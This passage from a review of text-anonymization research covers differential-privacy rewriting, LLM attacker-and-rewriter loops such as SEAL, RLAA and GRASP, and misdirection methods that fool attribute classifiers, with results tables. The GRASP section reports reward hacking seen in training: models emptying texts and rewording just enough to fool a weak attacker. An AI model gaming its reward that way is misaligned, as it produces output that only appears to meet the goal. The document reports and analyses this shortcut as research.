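| 18.7 | YAKE | 57.5 | 88.7 | 67.8 |
| 187 | Even | 30.8 | 81.4 | 49.7 |
| 187 | YAKE | 73.4 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| 935 | Even | 72.8 | 88.8 | 84.4 |
| 935 | YAKE | 87.0 | 91.4 | 86.0 |

YAKE gives keywords a smaller share of the budget, and so more noise, than the words around them. This preserves more of the opinion but makes the author easier to identify. It also leaves more names and other identifiers in place, about 15% of them at the smallest budget, compared with 1% when the budget is divided evenly.

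How the budget is divided matters much less than whether the attacker has seen rewritten text. With the smallest budget, divided evenly, the sentiment classifier does no better than chance, yet the adaptive attacker scores 77.5. One likely reason is that the program leaves common words such as "the" and "was" unchanged unless they fall inside a phrase, and stylometry relies on these words. Leaving them unchanged also breaks the formal guarantee, because an attacker can rule out any original in which they differ.

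The researchers report an average relative gain of +0.13 for this setting. They average the results for both attackers with the share of identifiers left in the text, so fooling the static attacker improves a rewrite's score. With only the adaptive attacker and the sentiment score, the relative gain is 48.1/87.8 − 77.5/94.4 = −0.27.

### Losses of style

Sentiment scores do not measure whether a rewrite still sounds conversational. In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) applied DP-MLM and Mattern and colleagues' GPT-2 method to 9,691 web documents, ranging from personal blogs to legal terms. The privacy budgets ran from 10 to 250 per token. Arnold counted how often 67 grammatical features, such as past tenses, pronouns and questions, appeared before and after rewriting.

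Both methods removed personal pronouns, direct questions and words for time and place. The rewritten blogs and opinion pieces sounded more like impersonal reports. The GPT-2 method used conjunctions such as "while" and "whereas" almost 2.5 times as often as the human writers, and lost many uses of "because" and "although". DP-MLM mostly kept the frequency of each feature within 50% of the original.

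Some of these losses could protect the author, because pronouns and references to places can reveal attributes, and a uniform style gives an attacker fewer clues. But Arnold did not test the rewritten texts against an attacker, so it is unclear how much of the change helps hide the author.

As the budget grew, DP-MLM's output moved closer to the original style, while the GPT-2 method's output stopped getting closer well short of it. Arnold attributes this to the narrow collection of paraphrases used to train GPT-2. In Li and colleagues' attacks, the GPT-2 method's empirical budget also hardly changed with the nominal one. Much of the difference between this method's rewrites and the originals therefore comes from the model itself and would remain even with almost no noise.

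### What the formal guarantee adds

Defenders of formal guarantees point to past failures of informal ones. Utpala and colleagues recall that in 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search logs with random numbers in place of names, and that people were soon identified from their searches. Attackers also keep improving. A paraphrase tested in 2023 could not have been tested against Claude Fable 5.2, which can name the writers of many unpublished peer reviews from memory. A differential privacy bound applies even to attackers like this that don't exist yet when the text is rewritten.

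Critics reply that readable paraphrases of 100 words need privacy budgets (ε) in the thousands. At that level the bound rules out almost nothing, so any protection must come from the paraphrase itself. Utpala and colleagues partly accept this in practice, since they compare methods by attack results instead of by ε.

Many programs restrict a model to its 40 highest-scoring tokens, which makes the text more coherent but destroys the privacy guarantee. A token outside the top 40 has a probability of zero, and if another original would have put it in the top 40, no finite ε can bound the ratio between the two probabilities. In one experiment, the group ran FLAN-T5 on the IMDb reviews with and without this restriction, and did not clip the scores in either case.

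| Tokens allowed | Temperature | Sentiment | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Top 40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Top 40 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The attacker scored 0.93 on the original reviews. At the lowest temperature, paraphrasing without any guarantee reduces this to 0.41, and restoring the guarantee lowers it by only another 0.03. At a sentiment score of 0.67, the two versions protect the author almost equally well. Clipping the scores at a temperature of 1.0 gives 0.66 for sentiment and 0.25 for the attacker, so clipping may help a little. For this model and attacker, the critics are right that most of the protection comes from the paraphrasing. Neither the experiment nor the privacy bound at these budgets establishes what a stronger attacker would find.

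A formal guarantee also depends on a correct proof. ADePT's developers underestimated how far apart two encoded texts could be, and *DP-Rewrite* (2022) notes that the method therefore violated differential privacy. According to the corrected formula that Igamberdiev and Habernal use, the noise for an encoding of n numbers was too small by a factor of √n, or 32 when n is 1,024. DP-Prompt's proof assumes that the model has not trained on the kind of text it is rewriting. Utpala and colleagues admit that this may be false for public reviews, though they doubt that it affects their results much.

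The defenders' best reply is that the bound describes the worst case, such as two texts on different subjects. Changing only the author's home town in a review would change the model's scores by far less than the full range R, so the output may reveal much less about the town than the budget allows. According to Igamberdiev and Habernal, these methods need so much noise because they must make any two texts hard to tell apart. A guarantee limited to texts that differ in one attribute could need much less noise, but someone would first have to define which texts those are.

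## Rewriting guided by a language model that plays the attacker

Adversarial anonymization uses a language model to find the revealing details in each text, but it offers no formal guarantees. In Staab and colleagues' method, one model tries to infer the author's personal attributes from a draft and explains its guesses, and a second model removes the details that revealed those attributes.

### Infer, explain, rewrite, repeat

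The user or data holder first chooses the attributes to hide. The program then works in rounds:

1. The attacking model reads the current draft. For each attribute, it writes out its reasoning, its three best guesses and its certainty on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The rewriting model receives the draft together with this reasoning, and deletes or generalises the details that the reasoning relied on.
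3. The new draft goes back to the attacking model, which sees neither the original nor any earlier draft, just like an outsider who reads only the published version.
4. The program stops when the attacking model can no longer infer any of the chosen attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The draft after i rounds is t_i. The attacking model produces the inferences A_i = M_inf(t_i) from this draft, and the rewriting model uses both to produce the next draft, t_(i+1) = M_anon(t_i, A_i).

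Under its instructions, the rewriting model must change as little as possible and never invent anything. It may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I" or simply "I", but not to "my wife and I", which would lead the attacker to infer a false attribute.

The rewriting model uses the attacking model's written reasoning to choose which words to change. One of the group's examples is a comment about Belgian beer by a school principal in Cape Town. The attacking model guessed South Africa from the word "yebo", which is Zulu for "yes". After the rewriting model replaced it with "indeed", the next guesses were the United States, Canada and Australia. Microsoft's masking tool, which the group had already tested in 2023, blanked out "Belgian" but left "yebo".

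### One comment in four versions

Another synthetic example, a comment dated 2014, needed more rounds. Its 45-year-old author teases someone who graduated in 1998 about the Spice Girls, then recalls embarrassing fashions from their own school days in Texas.

| Version | Clues to age still in the text | Attacker's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1998 graduation, Spice Girls, teased bangs, neon windbreakers, shoulder pads, Madonna, "late 80s" | 43, 44, 45 |
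| First rewrite | Spice Girls, big hair, neon windbreakers, shoulder pads | 38, 40, 42 |
| Second rewrite | Neon windbreakers, shoulder pads | 42, 45, 48 |
| Third rewrite | A general fondness for looking back | 28, 32, 35 |

The second rewrite contained fewer clues than the first, but the attacker's guesses moved back towards the true age. Only the third rewrite, which changed the windbreakers to "certain fashion choices", left the attacker with no clue except the comment's tone, and by then most of the humour was gone too.

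Masking did much worse on this comment. Microsoft's tool removed the year, the band, the state, the singer and the decade, but the attacker still guessed ages of 41, 43 and 45 from the clothes and hair. It also filled in the masked name "Madonna" in its reasoning.

### The original experiment

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 of the 520 real Reddit profiles from their 2023 study, leaving out those longer than about 700 words. They covered the same eight attributes. GPT-4 was the final attacker, and in the main version it also attacked and rewrote the text within the loop.

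The attacker's accuracy was 86.7% on the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's tool had masked them. Rewriting with GPT-4 lowered it to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Even after five rounds, the rewritten comments had a higher average utility than the masked ones, which scored 0.76. Dipper, a model built only for paraphrasing, gave little protection and damaged the text a lot, so rewording alone does not explain the result.

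The 50 people who rated altered texts for the group also preferred rewriting to masking. They judged 100 masked texts and 100 that GPT-4 had rewritten in one to three rounds. They rated readability and meaning from 1 to 5, and answered yes or no when asked whether a text was typical and usable. The group then converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Masked | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
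| Readable | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Keeps the meaning | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Typical of online writing | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Usable in an online conversation | 0.37 | 0.93 |

To test whether the attacking model was necessary, the group also had GPT-4 rewrite the comments repeatedly without showing it any inferences. Five rounds without the attacker's feedback protected the commenters less well than two rounds with it. After five rounds of each, the attacker's accuracy was about ten percentage points lower with feedback than without.

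The results for location depended on how precise the location was. The figures below are the attacker's accuracy in per cent.

| | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft masking | 59.2 | 14.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4, one round | 61.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, two rounds | 46.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4, three rounds | 46.1 | 0 | 1.3 |

Three rounds of rewriting hid nearly every city, but the attacker could still infer almost half of the countries. A city tends to appear in a few specific references that a rewrite can remove, whereas spelling, vocabulary and everyday assumptions can all point to a country. The attacker's default guess may also matter. In the beer comment, the attacker guessed the United States once the evidence was gone. That guess protects a South African, but it would be right for an American however thorough the rewrite.

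Staab and colleagues argue that the remaining 41.6% accuracy overstates the danger, because the attacker gave more than 80% of its guesses after the fifth round a certainty of only 1 or 2. If every guess below 3 counts as a failure, accuracy falls to 7.7%. But uncertain guesses can still be informative. When the attacker guessed sex with a certainty of 1, it was right 66% of the time. The paper does not give the share of men among these users, so it is unclear whether this is better than always guessing the more common sex.

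Some attributes could still be inferred after rewriting because they were the subject of the comment. After three rounds, the attacker still made correct, confident inferences in 23 cases, of which ten concerned sex, seven relationship status, five education and one occupation. The comments were about topics such as giving birth, using dating apps or struggling with a college course load. The group doubts that even a human editor could hide the attribute in such a comment without removing most of what makes it worth posting.

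### Sending private text to a provider

Anyone who uses GPT-4 to hide their home town has to send OpenAI the unaltered text first. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call this a privacy paradox in *Look Twice before You Leap*. A stranger reading the published post might infer the town, but the provider always receives the full original, and the user has to trust the provider not to keep the text or build a profile from it.

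The usual solution is to run a smaller model on the user's own computer. Staab and colleagues had already tried a range of open models, and all of them gave better results than masking. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 came close to GPT-4. But a model of that size needs expensive hardware, so later work has concentrated on models with about 8 billion parameters, which can run on a good home computer.

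Small models often cut too much when they follow the same procedure. Duan and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B with a comment by an astronomer in Edinburgh, who jokes about hiking and recommends the climb up Arthur's Seat. The model described the astronomer only as "someone who enjoys spending time outside", replaced Arthur's Seat with "a trail in the area", and removed the jokes. This happens because the small attacking model reports weak or imaginary clues and the rewriting model acts on all of them.

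### Learning from a larger model's rewrites

Kim and colleagues trained small models to avoid such mistakes by learning from GPT-4o, a method called distillation. For their system, SEAL, GPT-4o ran up to three rounds of adversarial anonymization on comments from 275 synthetic profiles, and the researchers kept every draft with the attacker's inferences and a utility score. SEAL sends only these synthetic comments to OpenAI. After training, the small model rewrites real text without sending it to an outside service.

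In the first stage of training, the small model learned to rewrite a text, infer attributes and judge how much of the original a rewrite preserves. For rewriting, the researchers paired an earlier draft with a later one only if the later draft was more private and no less useful. They compared privacy first by how many attributes GPT-4o had inferred correctly, then by its confidence.

The second stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a text x with a better rewrite w and a worse rewrite l, training minimises

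−log σ(β · [log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x))]).

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a rewrite, π₀ is that probability before this stage, β sets how strongly the preferences count, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l than it was before this stage. This stage lowered the attacker's accuracy after one round from 0.458 to 0.379, while utility fell slightly, from 0.952 to 0.931.

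In the main comparison, on comments from the 25 profiles left out of training, one round of SEAL on Llama 3 8B reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 0.625 to 0.391. GPT-4o's own rewrites reduced it to 0.434 and were slightly more useful. Two more rounds of SEAL lowered accuracy to 0.263, but the score for preserving meaning fell to 0.665.

SEAL did less well on 500 harder texts, in which the clues are part of the story instead of single words. The attacker's accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.609 after one round and to 0.505 after three. The one-round result was worse than GPT-4o's 0.568.

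One of the researchers' examples shows how much a successful rewrite may have to change. The phrase "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" suggests that its author is a software developer. Microsoft's tool found nothing to mask, Dipper replaced "code" with "program", and some of the larger models wrote "glitches", which still sounds technical. SEAL produced "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which hides the occupation but loses the programming metaphor that was the point of the original.

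### An arbitrator that stops needless edits

Duan and colleagues tackled excessive cutting without any training. Their system, RLAA, adds a step between the attack and the rewrite, in which the same small model acts as an arbitrator. It grades the evidence for each inference as high (a direct statement), medium (a strong cue of style or topic), low (a vague stereotype) or invalid (an imagined detail). For conversations that may reveal many attributes, the program passes the high and medium inferences to the rewrite. For posts that mostly state a health condition outright, it passes only the high ones. The program stops when no inferences qualify. The researchers expect this to work because a small model can check a claim against a text more easily than it can produce a good inference.

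They justify the extra step with an idea from economics. For each round, they divide the utility lost by the privacy gained:

cost of privacy = (U_before − U_after)/(P_before − P_after),

where U is utility and P is the attacker's accuracy. Removing an imaginary clue still costs some utility but leaves P almost unchanged, so the ratio becomes enormous. The arbitrator never calculates this ratio. It rejects weakly supported inferences because acting on them is likely to be a bad bargain.

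The tests used 525 synthetic Reddit conversations and a set of real Reddit posts in which people mention a health condition. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large open model from 2025, was both the final attacker and the judge of utility.

| Texts and rewriting model | Arbitrator | Attacker's accuracy (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, original | – | 44.4 | 1.00 |
| Conversations, Llama 3 8B | No | 19.5 | 0.73 |
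| Conversations, Llama 3 8B | Yes | 21.3 | 0.88 |
| Conversations, DeepSeek | No | 20.6 | 0.83 |
| Conversations, DeepSeek | Yes | 20.9 | 0.92 |
| Health posts, original | – | 49.4 | 1.00 |
| Health posts, Llama 3 8B | No | 15.9 | 0.82 |
| Health posts, Llama 3 8B | Yes | 11.4 | 0.86 |

The arbitrator preserved much more of the conversations with almost no loss of privacy, and on the health posts it improved both preservation and privacy. It also helped DeepSeek, which has 685 billion parameters, so large models make needless edits too.

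Five people who had not worked on the system compared 50 pairs of rewrites by Llama 3 8B. They preferred the version with the arbitrator in 88.4% of their judgments and the version without it in 3.6%. In the astronomer's case, RLAA kept "Mate", the jokes and the mention of a view from a nearby hill. It may have kept too much, because in another example GPT-4 treated "mate" as one of several signs that a commenter lived in New Zealand.

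The arbitrator also makes mistakes. Three annotators checked a random sample of 200 of its decisions. With Llama 3 8B, it accepted 95% of the genuine leaks, but about four in ten of the inferences it accepted were not genuine. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected one genuine leak in seven. Using the arbitrator also roughly doubled the running time, from 95 to 197 seconds for up to ten rounds on a conversation on a high-end graphics card.

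Duan and colleagues also trained their own copy of SEAL with the published recipe and found a severe loss of content. On the conversations, the attacker's accuracy was 17.9%, but utility was only 0.46. Their table gives SEAL 9.3 out of 10 for meaning and 1.5 for readability, but these two scores are almost certainly swapped. They suspect that SEAL learned to keep editing but not when to stop. On different texts, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh measured a utility of 0.79 for SEAL after two rounds and 0.68 after five, so some of the damage probably comes from running too many rounds.

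### Rewarding the model for hiding attributes

SEAL can learn only from rewrites that GPT-4o has already produced. With reinforcement learning, a model tries its own rewrites and is trained to produce more of the kind that earn a high reward. An early example is *AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025), which first trained a small local model both to rewrite and to attack, then used the model's own attacks as feedback for reinforcement learning on its rewriting. The paper reports improvements of 12.3% in anonymization and 6.8% in utility over earlier methods.

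GRASP, which Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh published in August 2026, takes this approach further. It starts from Llama 3.1 8B after the first stage of SEAL's training and keeps a frozen copy of that model as attacker and judge. The model being trained writes eight versions of each text, and the frozen copy scores them. Let k be the number of attributes to hide, m the number for which the attacker still makes a confident guess, and c its average confidence in those guesses. The privacy score is

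r_p = 0.7 · (1 − m/k) + 0.3 · (1 − c).

The utility score r_u is the average of readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented content. The total reward is

R = 0.9 · r_p + 0.1 · r_u,

unless r_u is below 0.55 or the rewrite is less than half or more than twice as long as the original. In those cases the reward is −1. Training then compares each version with the other seven by calculating (R − mean)/standard deviation, and makes the better ones more likely. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the frozen copy.

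Each part of the reward blocks a shortcut that the researchers had seen during training. The length limit stops the model from producing an almost empty text, which would reveal nothing. The minimum utility score stops the model from removing more content in each round. The confidence term gives a higher reward to versions that lower the attacker's confidence, so the model can still learn from comparing the eight versions when they all expose the same number of attributes and would otherwise earn the same reward.

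The reward gives privacy much more weight than utility. With eight attributes to hide, concealing one more adds about 0.08 to the reward through the first term alone, while a drop in utility from the maximum of 1 to the minimum allowed, 0.55, lowers the reward by only 0.045. The minimum does not directly protect meaning, because a readable text with no invented content averages at least 0.67 even if it keeps none of the original message.

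The results fit these incentives. Both test sets come from Kim and colleagues' study, but here GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, served as attacker and judge.

| Set and method | Attacker's accuracy | Meaning | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, original | 0.620 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Main, Claude Haiku 4.5, five rounds | 0.365 | 0.755 | 0.880 |
| Main, SEAL, two rounds | 0.262 | 0.598 | 0.791 |
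| Main, GRASP, two rounds | 0.260 | 0.609 | 0.815 |
| Main, GRASP, four rounds | 0.195 | 0.421 | 0.683 |
| Hard, original | 0.781 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5, five rounds | 0.454 | 0.678 | 0.879 |
| Hard, SEAL, three rounds | 0.369 | 0.449 | 0.727 |
| Hard, GRASP, three rounds | 0.379 | 0.483 | 0.780 |
| Hard, GRASP, five rounds | 0.332 | 0.360 | 0.706 |

GRASP can hide more than the other methods, but its most private rewrites keep well under half the meaning. When GRASP and SEAL hide about the same amount, GRASP's rewrites are slightly more useful. On the hard set, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had slightly better overall scores than GRASP because they changed the texts much less.

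Protection also varied between attributes. On the main set, the attacker's accuracy for place of birth was 0.321 on the original comments, 0.125 after three rounds of GRASP and 0.500 after four. Because it changed so much in one round, the last figure is probably based on very few comments and is weak evidence about the method.

Running GRASP costs about 1% as much as using GPT-4o, and no text leaves the computer. A full round of rewriting and attacking takes 13.8 seconds, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the commercial services.

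### Penalising only the correct guesses

GRASP's reward penalises the model for every confident guess, even though a wrong guess reveals nothing true. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that when they penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to reword revealing details instead of removing them. It changed the wording just enough that the frozen copy guessed wrong, but GLM-5, a stronger attacker, could still infer the attribute.

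They support this with an accuracy of 0.430 on the hard set, compared with 0.377 for the normal reward. But the first figure comes from the second round of rewriting and the second from the third. Their detailed results allow a fairer comparison:

| Version of GRASP, hard set | Accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Utility, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reward | 0.519 | 0.436 | 0.377 | 0.773 |
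| Only correct guesses penalised | 0.521 | 0.430 | 0.395 | 0.779 |
| No minimum utility | 0.443 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| No confidence term | 0.785 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.996 |
| No attacker's feedback during rewriting | 0.478 | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.717 |

In the third round the difference is 0.018 instead of 0.053, and in the second the alternative reward does slightly better. Models do learn to exploit weak attackers in this way, and the researchers saw it happen in training, but these figures give little evidence that it did much harm here. The confidence term, in contrast, is clearly essential, because the model hardly changed the texts without it.

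Staab and colleagues found the attacker's feedback crucial for GPT-4, but the last row qualifies that finding. On the hard set, GRASP hides more without the feedback in every round but also loses more utility, and the balance between privacy and utility is about the same either way. This is probably because training against an attacker has already taught the model what attackers look for.

### Protection against which attacker?

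All of these accuracies depend on the choice of attacker. When Staab and colleagues repeated their test with other models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B inferred less than GPT-4 and so made the rewrites look safer than they were. Results from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B agreed with GPT-4's for four rounds of rewriting. After the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the protection by about four percentage points, perhaps because the rewriting had removed the particular clues that GPT-4 tends to detect.

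Changing the attacker can even reverse a result. When GPT-4 was the attacker, its accuracy at inferring age on the main set rose slightly after three rounds of SEAL, from 0.406 to 0.455. With GLM-5 as the attacker, accuracy fell from 0.762 on the original comments to 0.551 after two rounds. SEAL therefore appeared to fail because GPT-4 was poor at inferring age from the original comments.

Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, measured how often the result of a comparison depends on the attacking model. They compared pairs of altered texts from medical cases, court judgments and synthetic posts to see whether one version leaked measurably less than the other. Switching to a different family of attacking models changed the answer in 124 of 504 comparisons. Only five of these changes were reversals; in the other 119, a clear difference appeared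 or disappeared. Rankings of methods are therefore fairly stable, but a small advantage measured with one attacker may not show up with another.

Researchers have been slow to replace old attacker models. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (September 2026) still uses GPT-4 to infer attributes from SynthPAI comments. GLM-5 is newer, but it is not among the strongest models of late 2026.

A more serious gap is that the tests of SEAL, RLAA and GRASP used only static attackers, which had not trained on rewritten text. Against ChatGPT's paraphrases of film reviews, an adaptive attacker identified the author far more often than a static one. Attributes may behave differently from authorship, and a rewrite that deletes a clue completely leaves less to learn from than a paraphrase. Still, the published accuracies are best read as low estimates of what an adaptive attacker could infer. Duong and colleagues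 found that telling an attacker the rule behind a rewrite can be enough for it to infer the attribute correctly from texts that had misled it.

### Language models as judges of usefulness

The utility scores come from language models too, and these agree with each other less than the attackers do. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh had three models assess the main-set rewrites after five rounds of GRASP:

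| Model | Attacker's accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.198 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 | 0.202 | 0.710 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.195 | 0.523 |

A user who wants to keep at least 60% of a text's utility would accept these rewrites based on two of the judges' scores but reject them based on the third's. The ranking of methods is more stable than the scores. GRASP had a better overall score than SEAL in 33 of 36 comparisons across three judges, two test sets and six rounds.

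Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced DeepSeek with GPT-4o. On the conversations, the utility of rewrites by Llama 3 8B dropped from 0.73 to 0.61 without an arbitrator and from 0.88 to 0.84 with one, so the arbitrator's advantage grew from 0.15 to 0.23.

Human ratings provide some check on the language model's scores. In Staab and colleagues' study, the model's score for preserved meaning typically differed from the human score by 0.13 on rewritten texts. Its readability scores were higher than the human scores by an average of 0.11 for rewritten texts and 0.19 for masked ones. Nobody has published a comparable check for the most heavily altered texts from SEAL or GRASP, where the judges disagree most.

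Averaging several scores can also make a poor rewrite look acceptable. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tracked how the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", which suggests a low income, was rewritten. After five rounds, SEAL had turned it into "a significant amount of funds is being allocated to a particular area". GRASP's version was "It can be expensive to find a place to live", which the researchers praise as natural and coherent. It is easier to read than SEAL's version and hides the commenter's income, but it turns a complaint about the commenter's own rent into a general remark about housing.

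## Rewriting that makes the attacker guess wrong

Some methods deliberately create a false impression of the author, whereas Staab and colleagues did not let their rewriting model invent anything. This approach, called misdirection, leads the attacker to infer a wrong value instead of leaving the attacker unsure. The idea is older than rewriting with large language models, and the first systems grew out of attempts to fool classifiers.

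### Translating one group's style into another's

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *A4NT*, treated the problem as translation between groups of writers. Their system takes a teenager's sentence and rewrites it in the style of an adult, or the reverse. Translation software normally learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but no large collection exists in which teenagers and adults say the same things in their own ways. The researchers therefore trained two neural networks against each other:

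1. The translator rewrites a teenager's sentence.
2. A classifier receives the result, along with genuine sentences by adults, and learns to tell them apart.
3. The translator changes how it writes so that the classifier is more likely to accept its output as an adult's.
4. The two networks continue in turns.

With no other constraint, the translator could succeed by writing any typical adult sentence, whatever the teenager had said. Training therefore minimises the sum of three terms:

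−w₁ · log p(adult | s′) − w₂ · log P(s | s′) − w₃ · log M(s′).

Here s is the original sentence, s′ is the rewrite, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ balance the terms. The first term falls as the classifier assigns a higher probability to an adult having written s′. In the second, P is the probability that another translator recovers s from s′, which should be high if the meaning has survived. In the third, M is the probability that a language model trained on adults' writing assigns to s′, so this term rewards fluency.

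Shetty and colleagues tested the system on the posts of 19,320 bloggers and on 372 speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump. For age, the classifier had to separate bloggers aged 13 to 18 from those aged 23 to 45. The table gives the classifier's F1 and the rewrite's Meteor score, which measures overlap with the original and counts synonyms as matches.

| | Age, F1 | Age, Meteor | Gender, F1 | Gender, Meteor | Speaker, F1 | Speaker, Meteor |
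|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.54 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Original text | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewrite, without the fluency term | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Rewrite, with all three terms | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Many of the changes to the blogs were harmless, such as replacing a teenager's "wad a nice day" with "definitely a nice day". Others changed the meaning. An adult's "wife" became a "crush", and "i do believe all you need is love" became "i dont think all you need is love". The rewriting damaged the speeches most, turning Obama's "that's how our democracy works" into "that's how our horrible horrible trade deals".

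The researchers counted a rewrite as successful if the classifier then scored below random guessing. The speeches easily met that standard, because the classifier matched almost none of them to the right speaker. But there were only two speakers, so anyone who knew that the speeches had gone through this system could identify the right one by reversing the classifier's answer.

They also tested ten other classifiers on the bloggers' ages, which averaged 0.85 on the original posts and 0.53 on the rewrites made with all three terms. The best still reached 0.62 on the rewrites. An average of 0.53 is almost exactly what guessing would give, so it leaves an attacker less to exploit than 0.32 does, even though it is the higher score. All ten classifiers had trained only on unaltered posts, so the experiment does not show what an adaptive attacker would have found.

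### Swapping words until a classifier errs

Li, Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversary for Social Good*, changed only a few words in each text. Their program, Adv4SG, uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier err. Given a text and the true value of the attribute, it works as follows:

1. It trains its own classifier on public posts, because the user cannot see the attacker's.
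2. It scores each word by how strongly the classifier's answer depends on it and how much a replacement could change that answer.
3. It collects possible replacements for the important words. Some are near-synonyms that fit the context, and others are misspellings such as "l@ck" for "lack".
4. It makes a set of differently altered copies, keeps the most misleading one, and combines and alters the others again.
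5. It stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer, or gives up once it would have to change more than a quarter of the words.

In one tweet, the program changed "awesome" to "amazing" and "check" to "chechk". This switched the classifier's prediction of the author's gender from male, with 53% confidence, to female, with 84%. Misspellings work because the altered word is not in the classifier's vocabulary, so the evidence from the original word is lost. For gender on Twitter, near-synonyms alone caused errors on 56% of the texts the classifier had previously classified correctly, and adding misspellings raised this to 72%. Current language models can probably interpret misspellings such as "l@ck" as easily as a person can, so this part of the method is probably less effective now.

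Li and colleagues tested Adv4SG on about 23,000 tweets and 25,000 blog texts. Their main classifier was a BiLSTM, a type of neural network common before today's language models. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Texts and attribute | Words changed, on average | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, altered (%) | Accuracy if the attacker reverses each answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
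| Tweets, gender | 1.4 of 15 | 62.25 | 18.42 | 81.58 |
| Tweets, region of the US | 1.8 of 31 | 47.76 | 2.19 | – |
| Blogs, gender | 2.9 of 51 | 69.20 | 9.66 | 90.34 |
| Blogs, age group | 5.2 of 61 | 72.92 | 13.65 | 86.35 |

### What accuracy below the guessing rate means

Real protection would leave the classifier's accuracy close to chance, because when an attribute has only two values, an attacker can reverse the answers of a classifier that is usually wrong.

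Whether this applies to the 9.66% depends on whether that figure is a share of all the test texts or only of those the researchers altered, which were the ones the classifier had judged correctly. It is almost certainly a share of all the test texts, including the 30.80% that the classifier had misjudged from the start and that Adv4SG left alone. In the standard setting, 88.61% of the altered blog texts fooled the classifier about gender. The classifier had originally judged 69.20% of the test texts correctly, so the 11.39% of those that failed to fool it come to about 8% of the test set. This is close to the reported 9.66%, which averages over several settings, some of them less effective. The figures for the other attributes fit the same reading.

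After the rewriting, the classifier is usually wrong about both groups. An attacker who reverses its answers is right 90.34% of the time, 21 percentage points above the classifier's accuracy on the original blogs. The rewriting makes gender easier to infer for an attacker who knows about it, because Adv4SG used each author's true gender to decide how to change the text.

Reversal is less useful for an attribute with more values. Once the attacker has ruled out the classifier's first choice for a tweet's region, three regions remain, and picking one at random would be right about 33% of the time. The classifier's second choice would probably be right more often, because Adv4SG stops changing the tweet as soon as the true region is no longer the first choice.

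The attacker also needs a classifier that makes the same mistakes as the targeted one. Li and colleagues took the texts they had altered to fool the BiLSTM and tested them on three other types of classifier. On blogs, these misjudged the author's gender in 68% to 72% of the texts, so reversing their answers would still work fairly well. On tweets, they misjudged it in 43% to 51%, so an attacker would be close to guessing with or without reversing the answers. Adv4SG therefore hid the tweeters' gender better from these classifiers than from the BiLSTM it had targeted.

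### Protecting a second, wanted classification

Adv4SG limits how many words it changes, but it does not check whether the text is still useful for a particular purpose. Faustini, McIver and colleagues (2024), in *IDT*, added such a check. Their method uses two classifiers of its own, one for the attribute to hide and one for something worth keeping, such as whether a review is favourable. It then

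1. scores how much each word contributes to each classifier's answer;
2. selects the words that help to reveal the attribute but do not support the wanted classification;
3. replaces them with words that have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, trying one replacement at first and then more;
4. picks the version that fools the attribute classifier most convincingly without changing the other classifier's answer.

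The researchers then tested this version on a separate pair of target classifiers, which stood in for the attacker and the intended user. An attempt succeeded only if the predicted attribute changed and the prediction for the wanted task stayed the same. They counted only texts for which the targets had originally predicted both the attribute and the task label correctly.

| Texts | Attribute to hide (number of values) | Wanted classification (number of values) | Success, target of the same design (%) | Wanted answer kept (%) | Success, target of another design (%) |
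|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | Country (5) | Rating (3) | 61.7 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Trustpilot reviews | Gender (2) | Rating (3) | 45.4 | 99.9 | 26.2 |
| Trustpilot reviews | Age group (2) | Rating (3) | 43.5 | 99.5 | 37.6 |
| Learners' English essays | Native language (11) | Topic (8) | 44.9 | 97.2 | 42.1 |
| Shakespeare's plays | Old or modern English (2) | Play (17) | 68.1 | 85.3 | 40.2 |

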